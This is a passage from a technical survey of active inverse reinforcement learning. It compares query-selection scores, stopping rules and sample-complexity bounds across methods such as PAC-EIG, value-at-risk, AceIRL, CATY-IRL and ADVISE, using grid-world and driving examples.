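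This example is a little unfair to the original method, which sorts action probabilities into buckets before computing the entropy. Bajgar and colleagues used ten buckets in their experiments. With ten equal buckets, 99.97% and 99.9994% fall into the same one, and the score of $s_1$ drops to zero. But the flaw returns with less extreme rewards. If $a_1$ is worth 1.3 or 1.9, the expert takes it 65% or 86% of the time. These probabilities fall into different buckets, so the score is one bit again, even though $a_1$ is still certainly better.

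Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a related score in 2023 for learners that ask for a whole demonstration from a chosen starting state:

$$\alpha^{\text{Kweon}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H\big(\hat\pi^E(a \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the demonstration, and $\hat\pi^E$ is the learner's prediction of the expert's next action, averaged over the rewards it still considers possible. The score adds up how unpredictable the expert's actions are along $\tau$. Asking more questions helps when an action is unpredictable because the learner doesn't know the reward, but not when it is unpredictable because the expert doesn't care which action to take.

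Bajgar and colleagues built a 6-by-6 grid in which this confusion stops learning altogether. One corner is a "jail" with no exit. All five actions have the same effect there, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses among them uniformly, and the entropy is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, the highest possible with five actions. A demonstration that starts in the jail stays there and has maximum entropy at every step, so no other starting state can score higher. Because the expert's actions in the jail are equally likely under every reward, the answer changes neither the learner's distribution nor the scores, and the learner keeps asking about the jail indefinitely.

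The same problem occurs in less contrived states. If three actions in a state are equally good and the learner knows it, the state scores about $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. A state where one of two actions is best, but the learner doesn't know which, scores at most one bit.

The remedy is to subtract the part of the entropy that would remain even if the learner knew the reward:

$$I(a; r \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(a \mid s, r)\big].$$

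This quantity, the mutual information between the answer and the reward, is zero in the jail because both terms are 2.32 bits. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) applied the idea to a simulated human–robot system. When answers were noisier, active querying needed more queries, but its advantage over the passive alternative grew. The paper attributes this larger advantage partly to separating noise in the answers from uncertainty about the reward.

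However, an expert who acts at random can still be informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses which of 100 mazes the expert will demonstrate in, and it often picks mazes whose goals are walled off. The expert moves uniformly at random in such a maze, which reveals that no reachable square is better than another. This is new information because the actions lead to different squares, whereas in the jail the learner already knew that all actions had the same effect.

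### Risk in the wrong place

Brown and colleagues score a state by how much the learner stands to lose there. For each sampled reward, they compute the gap between the best possible value from state $s$ and the value under the apprentice policy $\pi^A$. They then take a high quantile of these losses, called the value-at-risk:

$$\alpha^{\text{Brown}}(s) = \mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}\big(V^*(s) - V^{\pi^A}(s) \mid D\big).$$

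With 100 sampled rewards, this is roughly the fifth-largest loss. (They use a confidence bound on the quantile, to allow for the limited sample.)

This handles both earlier problems. The loss in the jail is zero under every reward, because every policy does equally well there. In the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, the loss in $s_1$ is always zero, while in $s_0$ it is 1 with probability 0.09, so the 0.95 quantile is 1 and the learner asks about $s_0$. At the 0.90 quantile, however, both states would score zero, because a 9% chance of loss is too small to affect it.

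In a simulated motorway task, the states with high value-at-risk were the kind a careful driver never demonstrates. As Brown and colleagues supplied more initial demonstrations, these states shifted towards rarer situations and corner cases.

Value-at-risk can still lead the learner to ask about the wrong state, because the loss from a state includes mistakes made later. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two decisions in a row. Both actions in $s_0$ lead to $s_1$, one with a reward of 2 and the other with −2. In $s_1$, one action yields 10 and the other −10, and the episode ends. The learner knows the possible rewards in each state but not which action gives which.

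With $\gamma = 0.9$, an apprentice that picks actions at random has a loss of $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$ from $s_0$ and 10 from $s_1$, so the learner asks about $s_0$. (For an apprentice that commits to one action, the values-at-risk are 22 and 20, which rank the states the same way.) If episodes start in either state with equal probability, learning the right action in $s_0$ reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5. Learning the right action in $s_1$ would have reduced it to 1.

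The problem depends on the expert labelling one state at a time, because a demonstration that starts in $s_0$ passes through $s_1$ and shows the expert's choice in both states. For single labels, Bajgar and colleagues suggest counting only the loss from the decision in the state itself. They also say value-at-risk remains a strong option in practice.

### Asking where the policy may be wrong

Their own score, PAC-EIG, starts from that idea. EIG stands for "expected information gain" and PAC for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the apprentice policy's regret should be below some tolerance $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

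The immediate regret of the apprentice's choice in state $s$, compared with action $a$, is

$$R^*(s,a) = \max\big\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s, \pi^A(s))\big\}.$$

It measures how much better $a$ would have been if everything afterwards went optimally. Bajgar and colleagues sort this number into three classes, recorded in a variable $E_{s,a}$:

- correct, if the immediate regret is zero;
- approximately correct, if it is above zero but below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$;
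- not correct, if it is $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ or more.

The factor $1 - \gamma$ is there because a loss of $c$ at every step adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, a single decision may lose up to 0.01.

The score is the information that the expert's answer is expected to give about all these classes together:

$$\alpha^{\text{PAC-EIG}}(s_0) = I(\tau; E \mid s_0, D).$$

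To estimate the score, the learner classifies the apprentice's choices under each of its sampled Q-values. For each sample, it then simulates an expert's answer and divides the probability of that answer given the classification by the answer's overall probability. The estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio.

Classifying each action separately avoids a problem with scoring questions by how much they reveal about total regret, which is that useful questions can score zero. Suppose the apprentice takes an action worth 0. Of two other actions, one is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which. Picking one of the two at random would yield −25 on average, so an apprentice that maximises its expected return stays with the action worth 0. Its regret is certainly 50. Since the learner already knows the total, asking which action is better would score zero, and the learner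 would never ask, even though the answer would let it gain 50.

In the policy-entropy example, PAC-EIG gives $s_1$ a score of zero and correctly selects $s_0$. A single expert action in $s_0$ provides only about 0.046 bits, because the expert often picks the worse action and the two actions are probably equally good. An adviser who could reliably say whether $a_2$ beats $a_1$ would provide about 0.44 bits, more than nine times as much. An acquisition function designed for advice would therefore rank states somewhat differently from one designed for action labels, since some states are informative only if the answer is reliable.

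PAC-EIG does less well on the two decisions in a row. Bajgar and colleagues write that it would choose $s_1$ if the tolerance is large enough and be indifferent if it is small. But by their definition, an answer in $s_0$ distinguishes "correct" from one of the other two classes whatever the tolerance. With $\beta = 2$, a query is worth about 0.996 bits in $s_0$ and 1.000 in $s_1$. The learner picks $s_1$, but only because the expert is slightly less likely to make a mistake there, where the stakes are higher. The score barely reflects that a mistake in $s_1$ loses five times as much reward.

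Unlike value-at-risk, PAC-EIG is guaranteed not to get stuck. As long as the apprentice policy does not meet the PAC condition, the answer in at least one state will provide at least a fixed minimum of information. Bajgar and colleagues use this to bound the expected number of queries. They also offer a variant, Reward-EIG, that measures information about the reward. It suits studies that aim to learn the reward, such as research into what motivates mice in a maze, and it may ask about states that the apprentice already avoids.

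### How the scores compare

Bajgar and colleagues tested the scores on three kinds of grid with 16 random seeds each. Every run lasted 150 queries.

| Grid | $\beta$ | Answer to a query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 with a jail, three unknown rewards | 4 | Demonstration | PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs; action entropy asked only about the jail |
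| 10×10, a random reward in every state, two starting states | 4 | One action | PAC-EIG weighted by visits reached zero regret by query 50 |
| 8×8, a random reward in every state, any starting state | 2 | One action | PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG beat the older scores except value-at-risk, which roughly matched them |

Another experiment on the 8×8 grid used demonstrations of up to five steps and compared the paper's scores with action entropy and random choice. Action entropy stopped making much progress after about 50 queries, because it kept returning to states where several actions were similarly good.

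The 10×10 result depends on the weighting. The weighted score multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the discounted number of visits the apprentice is expected to make there. With only two starting states, large parts of the grid hardly matter, and the weighting steers queries away from them. Without it, PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of ignoring irrelevant states more clearly than the benefit of measuring information about regret. The obvious comparison would be value-at-risk with the same weighting, which Bajgar and colleagues don't report.

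These tests also favour the learner because the simulated expert followed exactly the Boltzmann formula that the learner assumed, with the same $\beta$, and the rewards on the random grids came from the learner's own prior.

Older results suggest that careful selection helps mainly when informative states are rare. Brown and colleagues found little difference between value-at-risk and random choice for critique queries on grids where almost every state carried some information. On a grid with a barrier, where any state could be the starting point, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as value-at-risk queries to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern for choosing environments. When all the environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them did not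 help. With the 100 varied mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100.

Whether to ask for single actions or demonstrations depends on how much effort each requires from the expert. An earlier workshop paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), compared the two. The learner learned more per query from demonstrations. However, demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and on grids with a random reward in every state, the learner learned more from asking about the same number of separately chosen states than from one demonstration. For a driver in a simulator, driving for nine seconds is probably easier than judging nine unrelated snapshots, so the demonstration may still be the better request.

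Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) took active IRL beyond small grids in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They approximate the distribution over Q-values with a neural network, which avoids the slow sampling. They tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, where each answer was a ten-step stretch of expert behaviour. Reward-EIG and value-at-risk both clearly beat random queries. They did not test PAC-EIG there.

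In that experiment, however, the learner could choose only from 100 states sampled from the expert's own recordings, so it could never ask about the states an expert avoids, where advice helps most.

The same paper shows how much an acquisition function depends on the distribution it is computed from. On grids, the new method nearly matched slow but accurate sampling. With the same acquisition function, Reward-EIG, an older approximation called AVRIL stalled after ten queries. AVRIL was badly overconfident, which keeps a learner from asking about states where it is wrongly certain of the reward. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time.

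### When the learner has to travel

All the methods so far let the learner ask about any state, or any state on a list, by naming it. This is realistic in a simulator, which can place a car anywhere. But a robot in an unfamiliar building has to get to a place before it can ask what to do there, and it may not know which actions will take it there.

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case with a method called AceIRL. At every step the learner observes where its action took it and which action the expert recommends. In their illustration, the learner stands where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. The expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may still prefer treasure to carrots, since the path to the treasure may be very hard to walk. The learner can interpret the recommendation only after it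 has explored the paths.

AceIRL keeps a margin of error for the reward of each action $a$ in each state $s$ at each step $h$ of an episode:

$$C^h(s,a) = (H-h)\, R_{\max}\, \min\Big(1,\; 2\sqrt{2\ell / n}\Big).$$

An episode lasts $H$ steps, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried this action there, and $\ell$ is a term that grows slowly with $n$. The error that matters at an early step also includes the errors further along the route, so the method adds them up backwards from the end of the episode:

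$$\bar E^h(s,a) = \min\Big((H-h)R_{\max},\;\; C^h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \bar E^{h+1}(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the learner's current estimate of the transition probabilities. A simple version of AceIRL treats uncertainty as if it were a reward and plans the route that collects the most of it.

That version heads for states where the error has been large, even if another visit won't reduce it much, and it tries to reduce the error for all policies, including obviously bad ones. The full version instead predicts how much each route would reduce the error and considers only policies that could still be optimal.

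Lindner and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to bring regret below 40% of the gap between the best and the worst policy. They averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Four paths | Small grid |
|---|---|---|
| Can sample any state, uniformly | 1,900 | 43 |
| Must travel, explores at random | 17,840 | 45 |
| Must travel, simple AceIRL | 24,180 | 46 |
| Must travel, full AceIRL | 10,780 | 48 |

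Having to travel to a state, rather than sampling any state directly, hardly mattered on the small grid. On the four paths, with 50 episodes between updates of the exploration plan, it multiplied the number of samples by more than five even with the best method, and simple AceIRL did worse than exploring at random. The worst-case theoretical bound is of the same order for a learner that must travel as for one that can sample any state, but that still allows a fivefold difference in the number of samples.

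Every sample in these counts includes a recommendation from the expert, and 10,780 recommendations are too many for a person to give by hand. Most would be repeats, though, and the simulated expert was deterministic, so a learner could store its answer for each state and step and ask only once. The learner could still use the remaining samples to learn about the paths without asking the expert again. The method doesn't count requests to the expert separately from samples of the paths, and a version for human experts would need to.

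### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget of queries. This suits an expert who is available for one afternoon, but it doesn't show whether the final policy is good enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves how fast regret falls, but still uses a fixed budget in practice. Its guarantee holds only after a warm-up whose required length depends on the unknown reward, so the experiments use a third of the budget for the warm-up. In several tests, the learner did better without any warm-up.

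Brown and colleagues stop when the value-at-risk is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ in every state. In a table-setting task with simulated demonstrations, the robot had to learn where a person wanted a vase or a spoon. The threshold in this task can be a distance, such as two centimetres from the right spot, so a user can choose it without knowing about rewards. The 0.95 value-at-risk stayed above the actual worst placement error on average, and the gap narrowed with more demonstrations.

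For other tasks, Brown and colleagues suggest expressing the loss as a percentage of the best achievable value, so that a user can ask for a policy within 5% of the optimum. This works only if that value is positive. If a driver's rewards are all penalties, the best value might be −2 and the apprentice's −3. The loss then comes out as −50%, which would fall below any threshold. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the percentage, although it doesn't change which policy is best.

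The PAC condition of Bajgar and colleagues is nearly the same rule, since requiring that regret reach $\varepsilon$ with probability of at most 5% amounts to requiring that its 0.95 value-at-risk be no more than $\varepsilon$. However, Bajgar and colleagues average the regret over the starting states, whereas Brown and colleagues check every state separately. By query 50 on the 10×10 grid, the weighted PAC-EIG learner had met the condition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, and its true regret had reached zero. Stopping there would have saved two thirds of the 150 queries.

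Both rules ignore how bad outcomes are beyond the quantile. If a policy is perfect under 96% of the sampled rewards and causes a fatal collision under the other 4%, its 0.95 value-at-risk is zero and the learner stops asking. A user who cares about rare disasters has to choose a much higher quantile, and the learner then needs enough sampled rewards to estimate it.

AceIRL stops when four times its error bound at the start of an episode is at most $\varepsilon$. This rule needs no prior over rewards, but it is very conservative. In a task with 20 states, four actions and ten steps, and with a 10% chance of error allowed, the learner has to try an action about 180 times in the same state and at the same step before its margin of error starts to shrink. Lindner and colleagues report when the policy became good in their experiments, not when the rule would have ended the questions.

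| Rule | The learner stops when | Assumption about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | It has used all its queries | None for stopping, though it needs a model of the expert to interpret the answers |
| Risk threshold (Brown and colleagues) | A high quantile of the loss is below $\varepsilon$ in every state | Boltzmann-rational, with known reliability |
| PAC condition (Bajgar and colleagues) | Regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Boltzmann-rational, with known $\beta$ |
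| Error bound (Lindner and colleagues) | The worst-case error is small enough | Acts optimally under the true reward |

A wrong assumption about the expert does more damage to the risk threshold and the PAC condition than to a fixed budget, because it changes when the learner stops as well as what it learns. At the yellow light, two "brake" answers gave the learner 98% confidence with $\beta = 2$, enough to satisfy a 95% requirement. If the driver is less reliable and the right value is $\beta = 0.5$, the same two answers justify only 73% confidence. The learner would stop after two questions with a more than one-in-four chance of being wrong, and its own calculations would not reveal the problem. A cautious user can guard against this by assuming a lower $\beta$ than seems likely, but the learner will then need to ask more questions.

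## Estimating how many answers a large state space needs

A stopping rule determines when the learner has asked enough questions, but an expert would like to know beforehand roughly how many to expect. Theorems on sample complexity, the number of observations enough to guarantee a given accuracy, give very different estimates. One guarantee for a task with 100 states requires trillions of answers, while another method needed about ten in a simulated task with 16,875 states. The estimates differ mainly because the methods have different goals and make different assumptions about the reward.

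### Recovering every reward that fits

The most demanding goal is to recover the whole feasible reward set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the number of expert answers this requires grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even under very favourable conditions. The learner may ask about any state, and the expert is deterministic, so one answer shows what the expert always does there. The MDP is also linear, meaning that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. This structure usually lets a learner apply what it learns in one state to others.

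The appendix of *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* has a two-state example that can be extended to 10,000 states for intuition. Each episode is a single choice between $a_1$ and $a_2$ in a randomly drawn state. The only feature is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, so $a_1$ earns the same unknown reward $\theta$ in every state and $a_2$ earns nothing. If the expert takes $a_1$ everywhere, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the largest reward allowed, is feasible. But if the expert takes $a_2$ in just one state and $a_1$ in the rest, the two actions must earn the same reward, so only $\theta = 0$ is feasible.

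A learner that hasn't asked about the exceptional state can't tell these two cases apart. No single estimate works for both cases either, because the two sets are a distance of 1 apart and no estimate can be within, say, 0.1 of both. If the exception could be in any state, a learner that must be right with 90% probability in either case has to ask about at least 80% of the 10,000 states, or 8,000.

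This argument holds however much an answer reveals about its own state, so advice that lists preferred and avoided actions for one state has the same problem as an action label. An answer that covers many states would avoid it. Lazzati and colleagues show that if the learner already knows the expert's whole policy, the bound no longer depends on the number of states, and the only remaining work is exploration, which doesn't need the expert. In the example, an expert who can truthfully say "always $a_1$" replaces thousands of answers with one sentence.

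*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends this result to experts who fall short of the optimum by an amount within a known range, and to some other ways of approximating large tasks. The appendix to the earlier paper shows that the dependence on the number of states remains even under certain extra regularity assumptions.

However, finding a good policy can take far fewer answers than the bound. In the example, one is enough. If the expert takes $a_1$ in even one state, $\theta$ can't be negative, so always taking $a_1$ is optimal. An exceptional state elsewhere would only mean that $\theta$ is zero and every policy is equally good. The other 7,999 answers help to describe the set of rewards, but they don't improve the policy.

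### Scoring rewards by how well they fit

Lazzati and colleagues avoid the bound by replacing the yes-or-no test of feasibility with a score. The non-compatibility of a reward $r$ is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible policy if $r$ is the true reward:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi^E}(r).$$

Here $J^{\pi^E}(r)$ is the expert's expected total reward under $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve. The two are equal for a feasible reward, so its score is zero.

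In their example, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. She slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the soup, so she always takes the muffin.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead of muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup far ahead of both | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
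| Soup slightly ahead of muffin, cake last | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible reward set excludes both the second and third rewards, although the second is nearly right. The score clearly separates these two, but it can't separate the second from the fourth, because an expert who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about how she compares cake with soup. The advice "cake rather than soup" would rule out the fourth reward. Lazzati and colleagues say that only further information, such as preferences, can resolve this kind of ambiguity, and they leave the extension to other feedback for future work.

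The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the third reward by 200 reduces its score to 0.01, although it still ranks the soup first, and the all-zero reward always gets zero, the best possible score. A threshold on the score therefore accepts some rewards only because they are small. The paper's appendix gives a multiplicative version of the score, which would avoid this weakness because it is a ratio.

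Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (short for "compatibility for IRL"), checks one candidate reward at a time:

1. It explores the environment without the expert to learn where actions lead.
2. It estimates from demonstrations how much the expert collects under the candidate.
3. It uses the exploration data to estimate how much the best policy would collect.
4. It subtracts the first estimate from the second and accepts the candidate if the difference is no larger than a chosen threshold.

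The expert contributes only to the second step. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that step requires just the average value of each feature along the expert's path. The accuracy of an average depends on the number of recordings and hardly at all on the number of states, much as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. For episodes of $H$ steps, $d$ features, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of demonstrations is at most of the order of

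$$\frac{H^3 d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear, so the bound also applies to continuous states. It can still be large. Ten steps, five features, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$ give about 46,000. The formula is better read as a statement about growth than as a forecast, since it is an upper bound and Lazzati and colleagues report no experiments.

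In the 10,000-state example with one exceptional state, the reward $\theta = 1$ has a non-compatibility of only 0.0001, because the expert is in that state once in 10,000 episodes. The lower bound does not apply to this score because the score gives rare states little weight. This is a drawback when rare states are dangerous. If the expert almost never skids, a driving reward that is badly wrong about skids would score almost as well as a correct one, so the adviser would still have to cover skids separately.

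CATY-IRL also needs someone to supply the candidates, and Lazzati and colleagues concede that the linear model is too strong an assumption for many real applications. *Reward Compatibility* adds a version for learners that can't explore, for instance because a car might injure someone, and must rely on existing recordings of how the environment behaves. The bound on the amount of data this version needs grows with the number of states and with $1/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the recordings. If that probability is one in a thousand, the bound is multiplied by a thousand. This version does not yet cover linear MDPs.

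### A guarantee that runs to trillions

Bajgar and colleagues aim for a good policy rather than a set of rewards, and they allow the expert to make mistakes. They point out that with a perfectly rational expert, one answer per state is enough to determine the optimal policy. Their theorem bounds the expected number of action labels that a learner using PAC-EIG needs to meet the PAC condition for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

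The proof divides the most information the learner could be missing by the least that a well-chosen answer provides. To bound the missing information, it compares each action the apprentice might take in a state with every alternative and sorts each comparison into one of PAC-EIG's three classes. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|(|A|-1)$ comparisons, so the missing information, measured as entropy, is at most $\log 3$ times that number.

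To find the least informative answer, suppose the policy still has a probability of more than $\delta$ of being too costly. Then in at least one state the apprentice's action must be worse than the best one by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ or more, with probability at least $\delta/|S|$. An expert is $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ times as likely to take an action that is better by exactly this amount, so an answer there has to reveal something. Bajgar and colleagues show that it reveals at least

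$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}.$$

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

$$N \;\le\; \frac{4\log 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

The bound grows with the square of the number of states, so doubling the number of states quadruples it. The number is squared because more states increase the missing information and also reduce the information each answer is guaranteed to provide.

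The 10-by-10 grid in the experiments had 100 states and five actions (staying put or moving in one of four directions), with $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. The learner could be missing up to 3,170 bits, and an answer is guaranteed to provide only about $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ bits, so the bound is about 9.1 trillion answers. With four actions, it would be 1.5 trillion. In the experiment, the learner met the condition by query 50, although it used the weighted version of PAC-EIG and the theorem covers the unweighted one.

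Much of the gap arises because the proof makes worst-case assumptions at every step. It divides the 10% risk evenly among 100 states and then among four alternative actions, and it assumes that a mistake lowers the Q-value by only 0.01 units. An expert with $\beta = 4$ takes an action that is 0.01 units better only about 4% more often, so a single answer gives almost no information about which action is better. The rewards in the experiment mostly lay between −10 and 10. If one action is better by a full unit, the same expert takes it about 55 times as often, and one answer is usually enough to identify it. But the formula still gives about 15 billion answers for a difference of a full unit, so near-ties explain only part of the gap.

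The proof also counts far more missing information than the learner needs. An answer that names one of five actions can carry at most 2.32 bits, so 50 answers carry at most 116 bits, less than 4% of the 3,170 bits in the proof. Bajgar and colleagues note that the learner can quickly rule out most of the possible apprentice policies, whereas the proof keeps them all as candidates. They also suggest counting only states that the learner can reach within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. On this grid that means ten steps, enough to reach most squares, so the saving would be small.

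A cruder method shows how loose the bound is. Suppose the learner asked about each of the 100 states 300,000 times and copied the most frequent answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, the chosen action would be within 0.01 units of the best one in every state, with 90% probability. The total regret would then be below 0.1. This method needs no careful selection and takes 30 million answers, about 300,000 times fewer than the theorem's bound.

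Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight, and it doesn't help in planning an expert's time. The experiment is a better guide, although 50 answers for 100 states is still one for every two states. Each state had its own random reward, so the learner had little opportunity to infer one state's reward from another's.

### Searching among candidate rewards

Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find a whole number someone has picked between 1 and 1,000, because each question can halve the possibilities. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a finite list of candidate rewards. The number of answers needed then depends on how many candidates there are and on the states where they imply different best actions.

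Each candidate $k$ has a probability $p(k)$ and implies a best action in every state. Write $h_k(s,a) = 1$ if $a$ is the best action in $s$ under candidate $k$, and $-1$ otherwise. The learner measures how far the candidates agree about a state by

$$W(s) = \max_a \sum_k p(k)\,h_k(s,a).$$

If candidates with 60% of the probability favour braking and the rest favour driving on, $W$ is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The learner usually asks about the state where $W$ is lowest. It then updates the candidates' probabilities without eliminating any, because the expert may have made a mistake.

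With $K$ candidates, Melo and Lopes prove that the learner identifies the right one with probability above $1-\delta$ after

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

answers. The rate $\lambda$ depends on how often the expert makes mistakes and on how the candidates' disagreements are distributed over the states. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The true reward is on the list.
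- Every candidate has exactly one best action in each state.
- The learner overestimates how often the expert makes mistakes.
- The candidates change their recommendations one at a time. More precisely, if states where no candidate's recommendation differs count as one group, it must be possible to get from any group to any other by steps at which only one candidate changes its recommendation.

Suppose the only open question is how close a driver should get to the car ahead before braking, and there are 500 candidate distances. As the gap narrows, the candidates switch from "drive on" to "brake" one after another, so the last condition holds. If the driver answers correctly 90% of the time and the learner assumes 75%, $\lambda$ is 0.1. The formula gives 86 answers for $\delta = 0.1$. With 500,000 candidates it gives 155, so a thousandfold increase adds only about 70 answers. Distance is continuous,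 but this makes no difference because the candidates divide it into a finite number of intervals.

The proof depends on this overestimate. If the learner assumes exactly the right error rate, $\lambda$ is zero and the guarantee disappears, although the method may still work well. Melo and Lopes used the exact rate in their experiments, and their test tasks had states with several equally good actions, so the theorem doesn't cover those results. For tasks with such ties, they suggest yes-or-no questions such as "Is braking a best action here?", which restore the stronger guarantee.

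In the experiments, the learner had 500 candidate rewards, one of them correct, and a simulated expert who was right 90% of the time. A driving task with 16,875 states took about 10 answers. That is close to the nine it would take if every answer ruled out half the remaining candidates, and it depends little on the number of states. The result depends heavily on having the correct reward on such a short list.

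A maze of nine rooms with only 900 states took about 20 answers. Its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, and the other candidate rewards were similarly sparse. Melo and Lopes suggest that many of these rewards therefore made the same actions best in large parts of the maze, so answers there could not distinguish them.

They also compared sparse and dense rewards directly, on a grid of 190 squares where the learner asked for the reward in a state instead of the best action. When only the goal had a reward, learning was slow, and choosing the questions carefully helped only a little. Nearly every answer in such a task is "zero", which rules out only the candidates that place a reward on that square. When the researchers made the reward denser by adding rewards that guide the agent towards the goal, learning was extremely fast, even if the learner picked squares at random. An expert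 who can't say much about progress towards a goal should therefore probably answer questions about actions instead of rewards.

The logarithm no longer helps if the list includes every possible policy, because there are $|A|^{|S|}$ policies and the logarithm of that number is proportional to the number of states. The condition on neighbouring groups also fails. Melo and Lopes point out that the learner then has to sample every state sufficiently, because an answer in one state gives no information about any other, and that active selection would bring a negligible improvement.

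### What a continuous task has to assume

The braking example shows that continuous states aren't an obstacle in themselves, but if the reward can vary freely from one state to the next, no finite number of per-state answers can cover the space. A feasible method has to restrict the reward so that each answer also applies to other states.

The usual restriction is again to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Ten features with 20 possible values for each weight give about 10 trillion candidates, but Melo and Lopes's formula uses the logarithm of that number, so it would give only about 320 answers at the favourable rate of $\lambda = 0.1$. That rate isn't assured, because rewards with ten features may not meet the theorem's conditions. If the features leave out something the expert cares about, the true reward isn't among the candidates and can't be found, however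 many answers the expert gives.

The lower bound shows that known features are not enough if the goal is the whole feasible reward set. The learner has to settle for a good policy, or for checking whether particular rewards are compatible with the expert's behavior. Some methods also require a clear difference between good and bad actions. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* mentions a 2021 method by Dexter, Bello and Honorio for continuous states, which assumes that a set of basis functions can describe the system and that the expert's actions are better than the alternatives by a fixed margin.

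A margin is a stronger assumption in a continuous task than it may seem. At some distance between where a driver should brake and where the driver can safely carry on, the two actions are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational driver answers almost at random near that distance, and a binary search places more and more of its queries there, so the assumption that the driver is right 90% of the time fails where the learner relies on it most. But mistakes near that distance add very little regret, so a learner that only needs low regret can stop before it has found the exact distance.

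## Grouping states so that one answer covers many

If the reward depends on only a few features, the learner can use an answer about one state to infer something about others. A more direct way to make one answer cover many states is to ask about them all at once, as Odom and Natarajan do in their 2016 method, ADVISE (from "active advice-seeking"). In their example, an ordinary active learner asks what to do at the yellow light at Seventh Avenue and Broadway, and the answer applies only there. A learner using ADVISE would ask about yellow lights at a whole set of intersections, so the reply "brake rather than accelerate" would apply to all of them.

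### The steps of ADVISE

The learner starts with demonstrations and a budget of questions. It then works as follows:

1. It counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, and learns a first reward and policy from the demonstrations alone.
2. It sorts states with similar action frequencies into clusters.
3. It scores the clusters by how uncertain it is about their states and picks the one with the highest score.
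4. The expert names preferred and avoided actions for the whole cluster.
5. The learner applies this answer to every state in the cluster, adds the resulting inequalities to the linear program, learns a new reward and policy, and returns to step 3.

The loop ends when the budget runs out. The learner forms the clusters only once, so the expert's answers can change the order of later questions but not the clusters. If the expert prefers one action and avoids three others in a cluster of 40 states, a one-sentence answer gives the learner 120 inequalities.

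Ideally, the learner would choose the groups and questions together to remove as much uncertainty as possible. Odom and Natarajan formulate this as an optimisation problem but consider it intractable, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of states. Their traffic task has 256 states, which allow about $10^{77}$ groups. ADVISE therefore forms the groups without regard to uncertainty and ranks them afterwards.

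### Clusters built from the demonstrator's habits

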